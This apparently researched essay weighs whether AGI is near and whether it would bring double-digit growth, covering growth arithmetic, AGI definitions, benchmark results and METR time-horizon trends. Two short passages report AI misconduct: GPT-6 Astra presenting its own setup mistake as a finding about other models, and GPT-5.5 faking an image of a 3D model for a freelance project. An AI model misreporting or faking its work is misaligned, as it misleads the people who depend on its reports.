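# Is AGI near, and would it bring double-digit economic growth?

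## The two questions and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do, though companies and researchers also use looser and stricter definitions. Some of the people who build AI expect AGI within a few years and very fast economic growth soon afterwards. Someone can accept one of these predictions and reject the other.

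Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead could bring growth of "30%/year and beyond". In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas quote both figures and disagree with them. They think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline, which would still be massive by past standards. They add that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.

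Very little of this disagreement is about the technology. Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already under way. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said he had a hunch that AI equal to a "country of geniuses" would exist within one to three years, but was less certain how long the revenue would take to follow. He put future growth at perhaps 10 to 20 percent a year and ruled out 300 percent. So even the optimists expect growth to be limited, and Moll and Imas point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

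*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects predictions of how much AI would add to yearly growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The highest figure comes from a simulation led by Ege Erdil, who does not himself predict such growth for the United States within ten years. Several of the people involved have a financial stake in the answer. Amodei sells AI, Moll has bet money against explosive growth, and Aschenbrenner runs a hedge fund. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the fund grew roughly tenfold in the first half of 2026 and then lost 65 percent in a quarter.

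### What the growth figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. The value of a loaf of bread already includes the flour in it, so that flour isn't counted again. Real GDP is adjusted for inflation, so it rises only when the country produces more or better things. Real GDP per person, which is real GDP divided by the population, is the usual rough measure of how rich a country is. Gross world product is the total for all countries, and much of the literature on AI and growth uses it instead.

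Output can grow because more people work, because they have more capital (machines, buildings, software), or because an economy gets more out of both. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and its growth is whatever remains after accounting for the extra inputs. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. A standard approximation ties these together:

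growth of output = growth of TFP + (capital share × growth of capital) + (labour share × growth of labour)

With a labour share of 60 percent and a constant workforce, 10 percent growth in the stock of machines and buildings raises output by only 4 percent. For output to grow by 10 percent, TFP would have to contribute the other six percentage points, three times the average growth of American income per person from all causes.

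This is why it matters so much whether machines can replace workers. *Explosive Growth from AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, argues that labour is probably the one key input that cannot easily grow in step with the economy. Firms can use this year's output to build more machines but not to produce more workers. If a machine could do a worker's job, investment would increase the labour term as well as the capital term, and the sum above would give a very different result.

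### Double-digit, explosive and accelerating growth

Writers on this subject often slide between three claims.

Double-digit growth is real GDP growth of at least 10 percent a year in a country at the technological frontier. Such a country already uses the best available methods, so it cannot grow by copying richer neighbours.

Explosive growth is growth of about 30 percent a year or more. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used that threshold for gross world product. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, defined it more exactly, requiring world output in some year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries from disasters. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and output then recovered to 91, it would have grown 30 percent in the recovery year but would still be below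 its earlier peak. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), to which Moll is a party, also uses the earlier peak for comparison, with a threshold of 15 percent for American GDP per person.

Duration matters too, because ten years of 30 percent growth would make the world nearly fourteen times as rich, compared with 30 percent richer after one year. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in the magazine Asterisk, one participant asked for at least ten times the past century's yearly growth rate, sustained for at least a decade. Taking world growth as about 3 percent a year, that is again roughly 30 percent.

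Accelerating growth is growth whose yearly rate keeps rising. Growth can accelerate without nearing double digits, for example by rising from 2 percent to 3 percent over several decades, and an economy that grows at a steady 12 percent is not accelerating. Some papers call accelerating growth "explosive" whatever its speed, which causes much confusion. Accelerating growth has a precedent of sorts. Davidson notes that the growth of world output sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, even though income per person at the frontier has grown at a constant rate for the last 150.

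People easily mistake a more modest possibility for any of these. A new technology can raise the level of output permanently but the growth rate only temporarily. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, which sped up productivity growth as it spread but stopped doing so once everybody had one. If AI made the whole economy 50 percent more productive over ten years, a very large gain, it would add about four percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. Added to growth of 2 percent, that gives about 6 percent. To hold growth at 10 percent for the decade, AI would have to raise output to more than double what it would otherwise have been.

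### Levels and rates

Moll and Imas recommend thinking about levels before growth rates, by first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years and then working out the yearly growth this implies. Doubling in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise takes 16.6 percent. The figures below assume constant growth rates.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
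|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

Slow growth in the early years raises the rate needed later. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires almost 25 percent.

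The same arithmetic helps in interpreting loose predictions. Moll and Imas cite a post by the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and they read this as growth of 100 percent a year. At that rate, output would grow more than 32,000-fold in fifteen years. The phrase could also mean two doublings across the decade, which takes growth of about 15 percent a year.

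Moll and Imas suspect that most people would name lower growth rates if they started from a future level of output. That seems likely, but the exercise gives less reason to think the lower rates are right. People's intuitions about how rich a country can get come from a world of slow growth, and they underestimate compounding even at slow rates. Growth of 2 percent a year for 150 years makes people nearly twenty times as rich, which few Americans in the 1870s would have predicted. Converting a growth rate into a level does show how large the claim is. Anyone who predicts 16.6 percent a year for 15 years should be able to say what a country with ten times the output would be producing.

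One historical yardstick is the American record. Jones (2026) reports in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has been stable at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electrification, the car, the computer and the internet. Growth was far higher in some years during the recovery from the Depression and the war mobilisation of the early 1940s, but those surges drew on idle workers and factories and soon ended.

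The other precedent is catch-up growth. Countries well behind the frontier have sustained very high growth rates by importing existing machines and methods. Cunningham's collection includes a comparison of 12 percent growth with the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. A frontier country has nobody to copy, so AI would have to supply the new methods as well as the extra labour. Growth of 30 percent has no precedent of either kind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes a doubling of the world economy every two to three years as unprecedented even by the standards of rapid catch-up.

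None of this rules out double-digit growth. Moll and Imas themselves stress that standard growth theory doesn't confine growth to single digits, and they can produce a growth explosion from an undergraduate textbook model with a few innocuous-looking numbers. The dispute is over whether the real economy would meet the model's conditions.

### The argument in seven premises

Set out in full, the case for double-digit growth within the next 10 to 15 years runs like this:

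1. AGI arrives soon, within years and not several decades.
2. AI replaces human labour across most of the economy.
3. AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself.
4. No necessary task stays so scarce that it holds total output back.
5. Firms, governments and households adopt the technology quickly.
6. Somebody buys the extra output, and the statisticians count it in GDP.
7. Nothing else stops the process, such as a shortage of energy, an ageing population, climate damage or war.

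The second premise requires more than the first, because AGI covers cognitive work and a large part of any economy is physical. According to a short version of Davidson's report from Coefficient Giving, the funder then called Open Philanthropy, AI would have to take over most jobs for explosive growth, including cutting-edge science, starting new businesses, and running and upgrading factories. To do the physical work, AI would need capable robots or an equally good substitute for human hands.

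All seven premises except faster research are required. If technology froze on the day machines became able to do every job, the economy could still use part of its output to build more machines, which would produce more output to reinvest. Growth could then be high if society reinvested enough and machines earned back their cost quickly. Faster research makes the argument a good deal stronger, since each generation of machines would be better or cheaper than the last, and it is the most natural route to growth that keeps accelerating. It also makes the argument less dependent on the other premises holding in full.

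In the simulation behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires automating close to 50 to 70 percent of them. Jones expects large gains only after machines have also taken over the vast majority of the tasks that people still do, because until then those tasks would limit everything else. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is about how far plenty in some tasks can make up for scarcity in others.

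It is better to judge each required premise assuming the earlier ones hold than to multiply separate probabilities, because the premises are not independent. A cheap and very capable AGI would make fast adoption more likely and would help to design the robots. Multiplying is still a useful warning against stories in which every step merely sounds plausible, since six premises at 80 percent each give 26 percent, and six at 90 percent give 53 percent. If a required premise fails, growth need not fall back to 2 percent. Slow adoption of a powerful technology might well produce the 4 or 5 percent that Moll and Imas have in mind.

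Moll and Imas divide the ground differently, into five assumptions that they say must all hold.

| Assumption in Moll and Imas | Where it falls in the seven premises |
|---|---|
| Fast, economy-wide automation | AI replaces labour widely; adoption is fast |
| Continued high spending on what gets automated, with no messy jobs, relational goods (where the buyer wants a human provider) or scarce physical inputs in the way | No scarce task holds output back |
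| Someone to buy the output, and firms that invest to produce it | The output finds buyers |
| No AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value | Nothing else stops the process |
| Explosive technology growth because AI automates research and development | AI speeds up research |

Their list leaves out the arrival of AGI because they are willing to grant rapid progress in capabilities. They treat GDP measurement as a separate problem, one that could keep real gains in welfare from showing up in the statistics. The seventh premise has to cover energy, demography, climate and conflict as well as cyber incidents.

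Their fifth assumption is the debatable one. They say the textbook model produces explosive growth because capital replaces labour, so a fixed supply of workers no longer limits growth. That reasoning does not depend on research speeding up. If it is right, showing only that AI will fail to transform research makes double-digit growth less likely but does not rule it out, because machines building more machines could still produce it.

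## What would count as AGI and how close current systems come

Whether AGI is near depends a good deal on the definition. The best systems of late 2026 meet some common definitions and fall well short of others. The argument that AGI would bring double-digit economic growth relies on one of the most demanding definitions.

### Definitions that give different answers

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, occupations or wages, but it makes no exception for physical work. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects this kind of financial test because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also generate billions.

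*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines AGI by levels instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. The levels depend on how a system compares with people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Emerging" AGI, the lowest level, requires only the ability of an unskilled person. "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, and "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. The paper rated ChatGPT as "Emerging", so on this scale a weak form of AGI has existed for years.

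Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and uses them at least as well. To measure this, they took ten broad abilities from an established theory of human intelligence, adapted the tests that psychologists give to people, and weighted each ability at 10 percent, so AGI means a score of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 and its successor, GPT-5, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

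That zero lowers GPT-5's total by only ten points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. The objection seems right, because adding up scores lets strengths make up for any weakness. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together, would have given GPT-5 zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system could score 90 and still have disabling amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that their definition also leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. This matters because employees have to notice what needs doing as well as respond to requests.

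Two other definitions come closer to this. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes AGI as a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could take on like a new remote employee, with the same software and the same vague instructions.

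None of these definitions quite fits the growth argument, which depends on machines replacing workers. To do that, the machines must work without a person checking everything and cost less than the worker's wage. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a system "Replacement AI", which performs almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people do. It covers physical tasks, which their definition of AGI does not, so AGI in their sense could arrive well before it.

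An AI that was a perfect remote worker would have the same limitation. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), the economists Dingel and Neiman estimated that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. An AI confined to a computer could replace people in those jobs, but it could only assist the nurses, electricians and cooks who earn much of the remaining wages.

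### Famous theorems and coffee mugs

Mathematics offers the most impressive evidence of what current systems can do. In autumn 2026, AI produced computer-checked proofs on three of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions listed in 2000. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, cite two of the proofs, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and on the generalized Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased.

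Kelly and colleagues at Google then show how the same generation of models handles questions about pictures. In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

They wrote questions that at least one of five leading models got wrong in four attempts. Four people then tried each question with pen and paper, and the final test includes only questions that at least three of them solved, typically in about a minute. The researchers also wrote close variants of each question, with changed names or layouts, making 136 families of four questions. They ran 18 models six times on every question, without tools, and estimated three probabilities. The table shows a selection of the results.

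| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 tries across a family | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

The middle column measures what a model can do at its best, and the last column measures what it does reliably. Even GPT-6 Luna looks nearly perfect in the middle column.

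The models lack some abilities and use others erratically, and each problem accounts for about half of the shortfall in the last column. The first half comes from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the second from questions that it sometimes got right. When a leading model failed in a family, it usually made mistakes on just one of the four questions and answered the others correctly every time, which looks more like unreliability than a missing skill.

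Vision is the weakest area and accounts for 73 percent of wrong answers. Longer reasoning also helps least on visual questions. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised the all-16 score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions, but by only 3 points on visual ones.

The test is limited as evidence about everyday work. It uses questions chosen because they trip up models, so error rates on ordinary questions should be lower. The human testers got 90.8 percent of the final original questions right, a lower score than 12 of the 18 models got on a single try. The testers weren't asked to answer 16 times, but if their mistakes were independent and equally likely each time, they would get all 16 right only about one time in five. The test therefore doesn't establish that people are more consistent than the best models, but it does show that they fail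 on different kinds of questions. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solve, while models did badly at counting objects, which people find easy. That makes the models' mistakes hard for a human supervisor to anticipate.

### Why paid work depends on reliability

When a computer can easily check whether an answer is right, a system's usefulness depends on its best attempt. A company can run thousands of attempts at a theorem, use a proof checker to discard the failures, and publish the one that passes. Programming is similar when the tests are good. But software can't check a consultant's report this way, so a person has to read it.

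Small error rates also compound. If a job has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 98 percent of the time, it finishes the job without a mistake 67 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it does so 98 percent of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and go uncorrected, so an agent that catches its own mistakes will do better.

Suppose a task takes a person eight hours. An AI does it at almost no cost and is right 80 percent of the time, but a person needs an hour to check each result and redoes the failures from scratch. The average human time per task is then 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.6 hours, so each worker gets about three times as much done. If the AI became perfect but people still spent an hour checking each result, each worker would get eight times as much done, and the number of people available to check would still limit total output. To remove that limit,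 customers and managers would have to trust the work enough to stop checking most of it.

### Tests on real work

AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. After getting early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the AI newsletter Latent Space put it in a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers in their own right". Agents do less well on work without clear tests.

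Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards it sets for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. They count this as failure because a manager would have rejected all of the work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a text budget, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as a key finding about the models rather than a mistake in its own setup.

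A second round followed in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings and rated their own output above better human work. This last weakness may matter most, because a system that can't recognise better work can't become much more reliable by checking its own.

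Epoch is one small organisation, and its choice of tasks makes AI look slightly less capable than it is. After the models learned to make acceptable basic charts, Epoch dropped that task from the test and began to automate it. Removing tasks as AI masters them skews the test towards those it still fails.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It measures how far AI can automate remote work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Agents receive real freelance projects, in fields from architecture to video animation, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best agent at first met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, with up to 24 hours and $150 for each project, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase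 in Digital Labor Automation*. Newer models may well do better, but even a doubling would leave about two thirds of the projects below professional quality.

The projects needed human judges. An automated judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.3 percent. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake the picture of a 3D model, and a judge had to open the model to catch this.

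AI does much better on OpenAI's GDPval, in which experts compare AI and human work on tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9 percent of comparisons, but the same model completed only 2.5 percent of projects on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval tasks come with the necessary context and a clear request, whereas the Index's freelance projects can take people several days and involve many files and specialised programs. For *GDPx*, another difficult benchmark, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they think advanced AI will be most valuable, such as chip design and finance, and the best model scored 12 percent.

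These percentages don't measure the share of the economy that AI could take over. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* argues that even high scores would not imply that AI could do digital jobs from start to finish, because the benchmark tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. It predicts that workers will delegate more of their work to AI.

### New games and a robot's body

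If AGI means being able to learn like a person, ARC-AGI-3 is the most relevant test. It puts an agent in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the agent must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent with a set-up that preserved its earlier reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes November scores for GPT-6.2 Astra of 100 percent with an adapted set-up and 70.3 percent with the standard one.

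This is close to how efficiently humans learn, but only in small artificial worlds. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

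GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 robot trials and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra's results varied widely by task. It succeeded in all 30 trials of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. But no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine, and across all models only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 trials. A factory could use a robot that always fits the part, even if it never does laundry, but a robot that succeeded at random 61 percent of the time would be nearly useless.

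Real hardware is harder. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 percent over 16 tasks on physical two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each task. Its predecessor had scored 19.6 percent two months earlier. The new model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

### Is AGI already here?

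The three kinds of system described above rate very differently under different definitions of AGI. The entries below are judgements, since nobody has formally scored these cases.

| Definition | Proves famous theorems, miscounts mugs | Finishes a day's programming, misses a report's key finding | Plays the toy piano, fails at laundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Matters little, as few jobs turn on either | Fails, because people must supervise it | Counts against it |
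| DeepMind's levels | High in mathematics, lower in vision | High in programming, lower in research | Leaves it out as physical |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Loses points for vision | Little effect, since the tests are short | Leaves it out as physical |
| ARC Prize | Fails, as people easily learn to count | Fails, if a new employee would learn it | Fails, as people learn it quickly |
| Remote worker | Passes in jobs without pictures | Fails | Leaves it out as physical |
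| Replacement AI | Fails where work needs good eyesight | Fails | Fails |

Some people think AGI has already arrived. Latent Space reports that "Greg", evidently OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are very uneven. There is a reasonable case for this view. The same kind of system proves theorems, writes software, learns new games and steers robots, and no human is good at everything either. Robot control is perhaps the best evidence of generality. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robots, ranks general language models first and second at robot control, ahead of every system designed for the purpose.

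Others think something basic is still missing. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers use models' strengths to cover for their weaknesses, for example by giving a model a huge amount of text to read because it can't form lasting memories. They expect this to fail on work that requires weeks of accumulated context. In their view a mind, like an engine, is limited by its weakest part. Mowshowitz similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", since it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

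The evidence for a fundamental gap looks weak for vision and is less clear for memory. On the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 tries right in 30.5 percent of question families and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 62.4 percent, so the gap in vision is shrinking with ordinary updates. For memory, the jump from 62.7 to 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a workaround can be good enough, at least for fairly short games, but nothing comparable exists for a job that someone learns over months.

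The sceptics have the stronger case on judgement for now. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on its predecessor in Humanity's First Exam, ARC-AGI-3 and robot control, but it averaged 65 percent on Epoch's own work, the same as GPT-6 Astra a month earlier. Over the same month, Anthropic's best score on that work rose from 65 to 82 percent. The two rounds may not be strictly comparable, but such a large rise makes it hard to call the gap in judgement permanent.

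## Arguments and forecasts on when AGI will arrive

The case for AGI within a few years has three premises: AI's measured ability has risen along steady trends; the inputs that drive it (computing power, algorithms, data and money) can keep growing; and today's methods will also close the remaining gaps in judgement, memory and vision. Researchers have good data on the trends, fair data on the inputs and very little on whether the gaps will close. Most of the disagreement about dates is over this third premise.

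### The time-horizon trend

The most widely cited trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, then looks for the length at which an AI agent starts to fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the attempts. Finally METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

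chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50 percent. METR also publishes the shorter task length at which it is 80 percent, which is H × 0.25^(1/β).

Despite its misleading name, an agent's "time horizon" measures how hard a task it can do rather than how long it works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved a third, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

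Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with an error range of 107 to 161. The horizon rose from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 5 hours 20 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to an unrelated set of machine-learning puzzles and gets a doubling time of about five months, but it relies on a language model's rough estimates of how long the puzzles take humans.

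By spring 2026 METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated task set that includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

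Extrapolating from the older data would have predicted this quite well. If the horizon started at Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and doubled every 131 days, it would grow by a factor of 6.9 in a year and reach 37 hours in late November 2026, close to a 40-hour week. The error range is wide, from 14 hours with the lowest plausible starting value and the slowest doubling to 129 hours with the highest and the fastest. The seven-month trend would have given only 19 hours.

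The table runs the same calculation forward from 40 hours in November 2026. It counts a working month as 170 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (latest estimate) | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 4.3 months (trend since 2023) | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | February 2028 | March 2030 |

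If the true starting value is 20 or 80 hours rather than 40, each date moves by one doubling time, so the horizon would reach a working year between April 2028 and October 2030. That range assumes that the trend continues, and it is based on a 50 percent success rate, whereas an employer would want a rate much closer to 100 percent.

### Why a week on the benchmark isn't a week of work

METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate jobs, even those with eight-hour tasks. Its human testers start each task without context, like new hires, whereas an experienced employee knows the project and works faster. Its tasks also have clear goals that software can score, unlike most jobs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons have grown at similar rates in many fields but differ greatly in length, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating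 a computer by sight than for software tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) makes the most detailed case that the benchmarks mislead. It compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use agents. For the best models of September 2026, extrapolating METR's results gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. In real research work, the agents reached 80 percent only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 and 177 times as long. Comparing the same models on both sides narrows the gap only to 33 and 41 times.

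Udinmwen (2026) reports more of the OpenAI data in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of the time on complex code for running models. If the 46 percent figure and the 12-minute figure describe similar work, fitting the type of curve METR uses to both points gives a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours. So agents fail much more often on real work than on METR's tasks, and the gap is widest at high reliability.

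A gap like this need not delay AGI for long. If real-world horizons were always 100 times shorter than measured ones but grew just as fast, they would be 6.6 doublings behind, a delay of two years at the latest doubling time and almost four at the old one. A widening gap would delay AGI more. Naam argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, and researchers may have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

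Controlled experiments avoid that problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud gave every participant the same task, speeding up a model-training script, and randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 got as far in 4.4 hours as the others did in eight. This 1.8-fold gain in people's productivity is large for two models released within the same year. But the task again had a clear score, since a script's running time is easy to measure.

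### Whether the inputs can keep growing

AI models have become more capable because companies have used far more computing power and have learned to use it better. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Ho and colleagues found in Epoch's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, though their data were consistent with anything from 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain each year, so the two trends together multiply effective computation by 11 to 14 a year.

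Using a finished model is also getting cheaper. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell about 40-fold a year. Even at 9-fold a year, an AI that costs twice a worker's wage today would cost less than a quarter of that wage next year. Cost is therefore a weak objection to the idea that AI will replace workers once it can do their jobs.

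Epoch's 2024 study of training costs found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that pace, a single run would cost $1 trillion about eight years later. No company could pay that without enormous revenue, so this trend must slow, probably by the early 2030s. Training text is also running short. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

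Optimists have a fair answer on data, since models now learn a great deal by attempting problems that a program marks, and developers can generate such problems in bulk. They also point out that investors are still paying. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the computing power coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic. Demand inside the companies is rising even faster than prices fall. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers' agents use $23,000 of computing a day, or nearly $6 million over a working year.

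Even forecasters with very short timelines expect growth in some inputs to slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect slower growth in both training computation and research staff, not counting any help from AI itself. Some of the recent acceleration may be a one-off. Developers have been moving a growing share of their computing into training on problems with graded answers, and once that share is large, the computing used for this training can grow only as fast as the total budget. Fast growth in inputs therefore looks secure for perhaps three to five more years. If AGI doesn't arrive in that time, the chance of it arriving in any given later year should fall, unless AI has taken over enough research to make up for slower growth in spending.

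### Whether the same methods will close the gaps

A new employee is often not much use for the first few months but becomes valuable after learning the firm's habits and what the boss dislikes. Current models don't learn this way. Their internal settings stay fixed after training, so they can only use their notes or the conversation so far. METR's tasks hardly test this kind of learning, because METR designs them so that a newcomer can do them.

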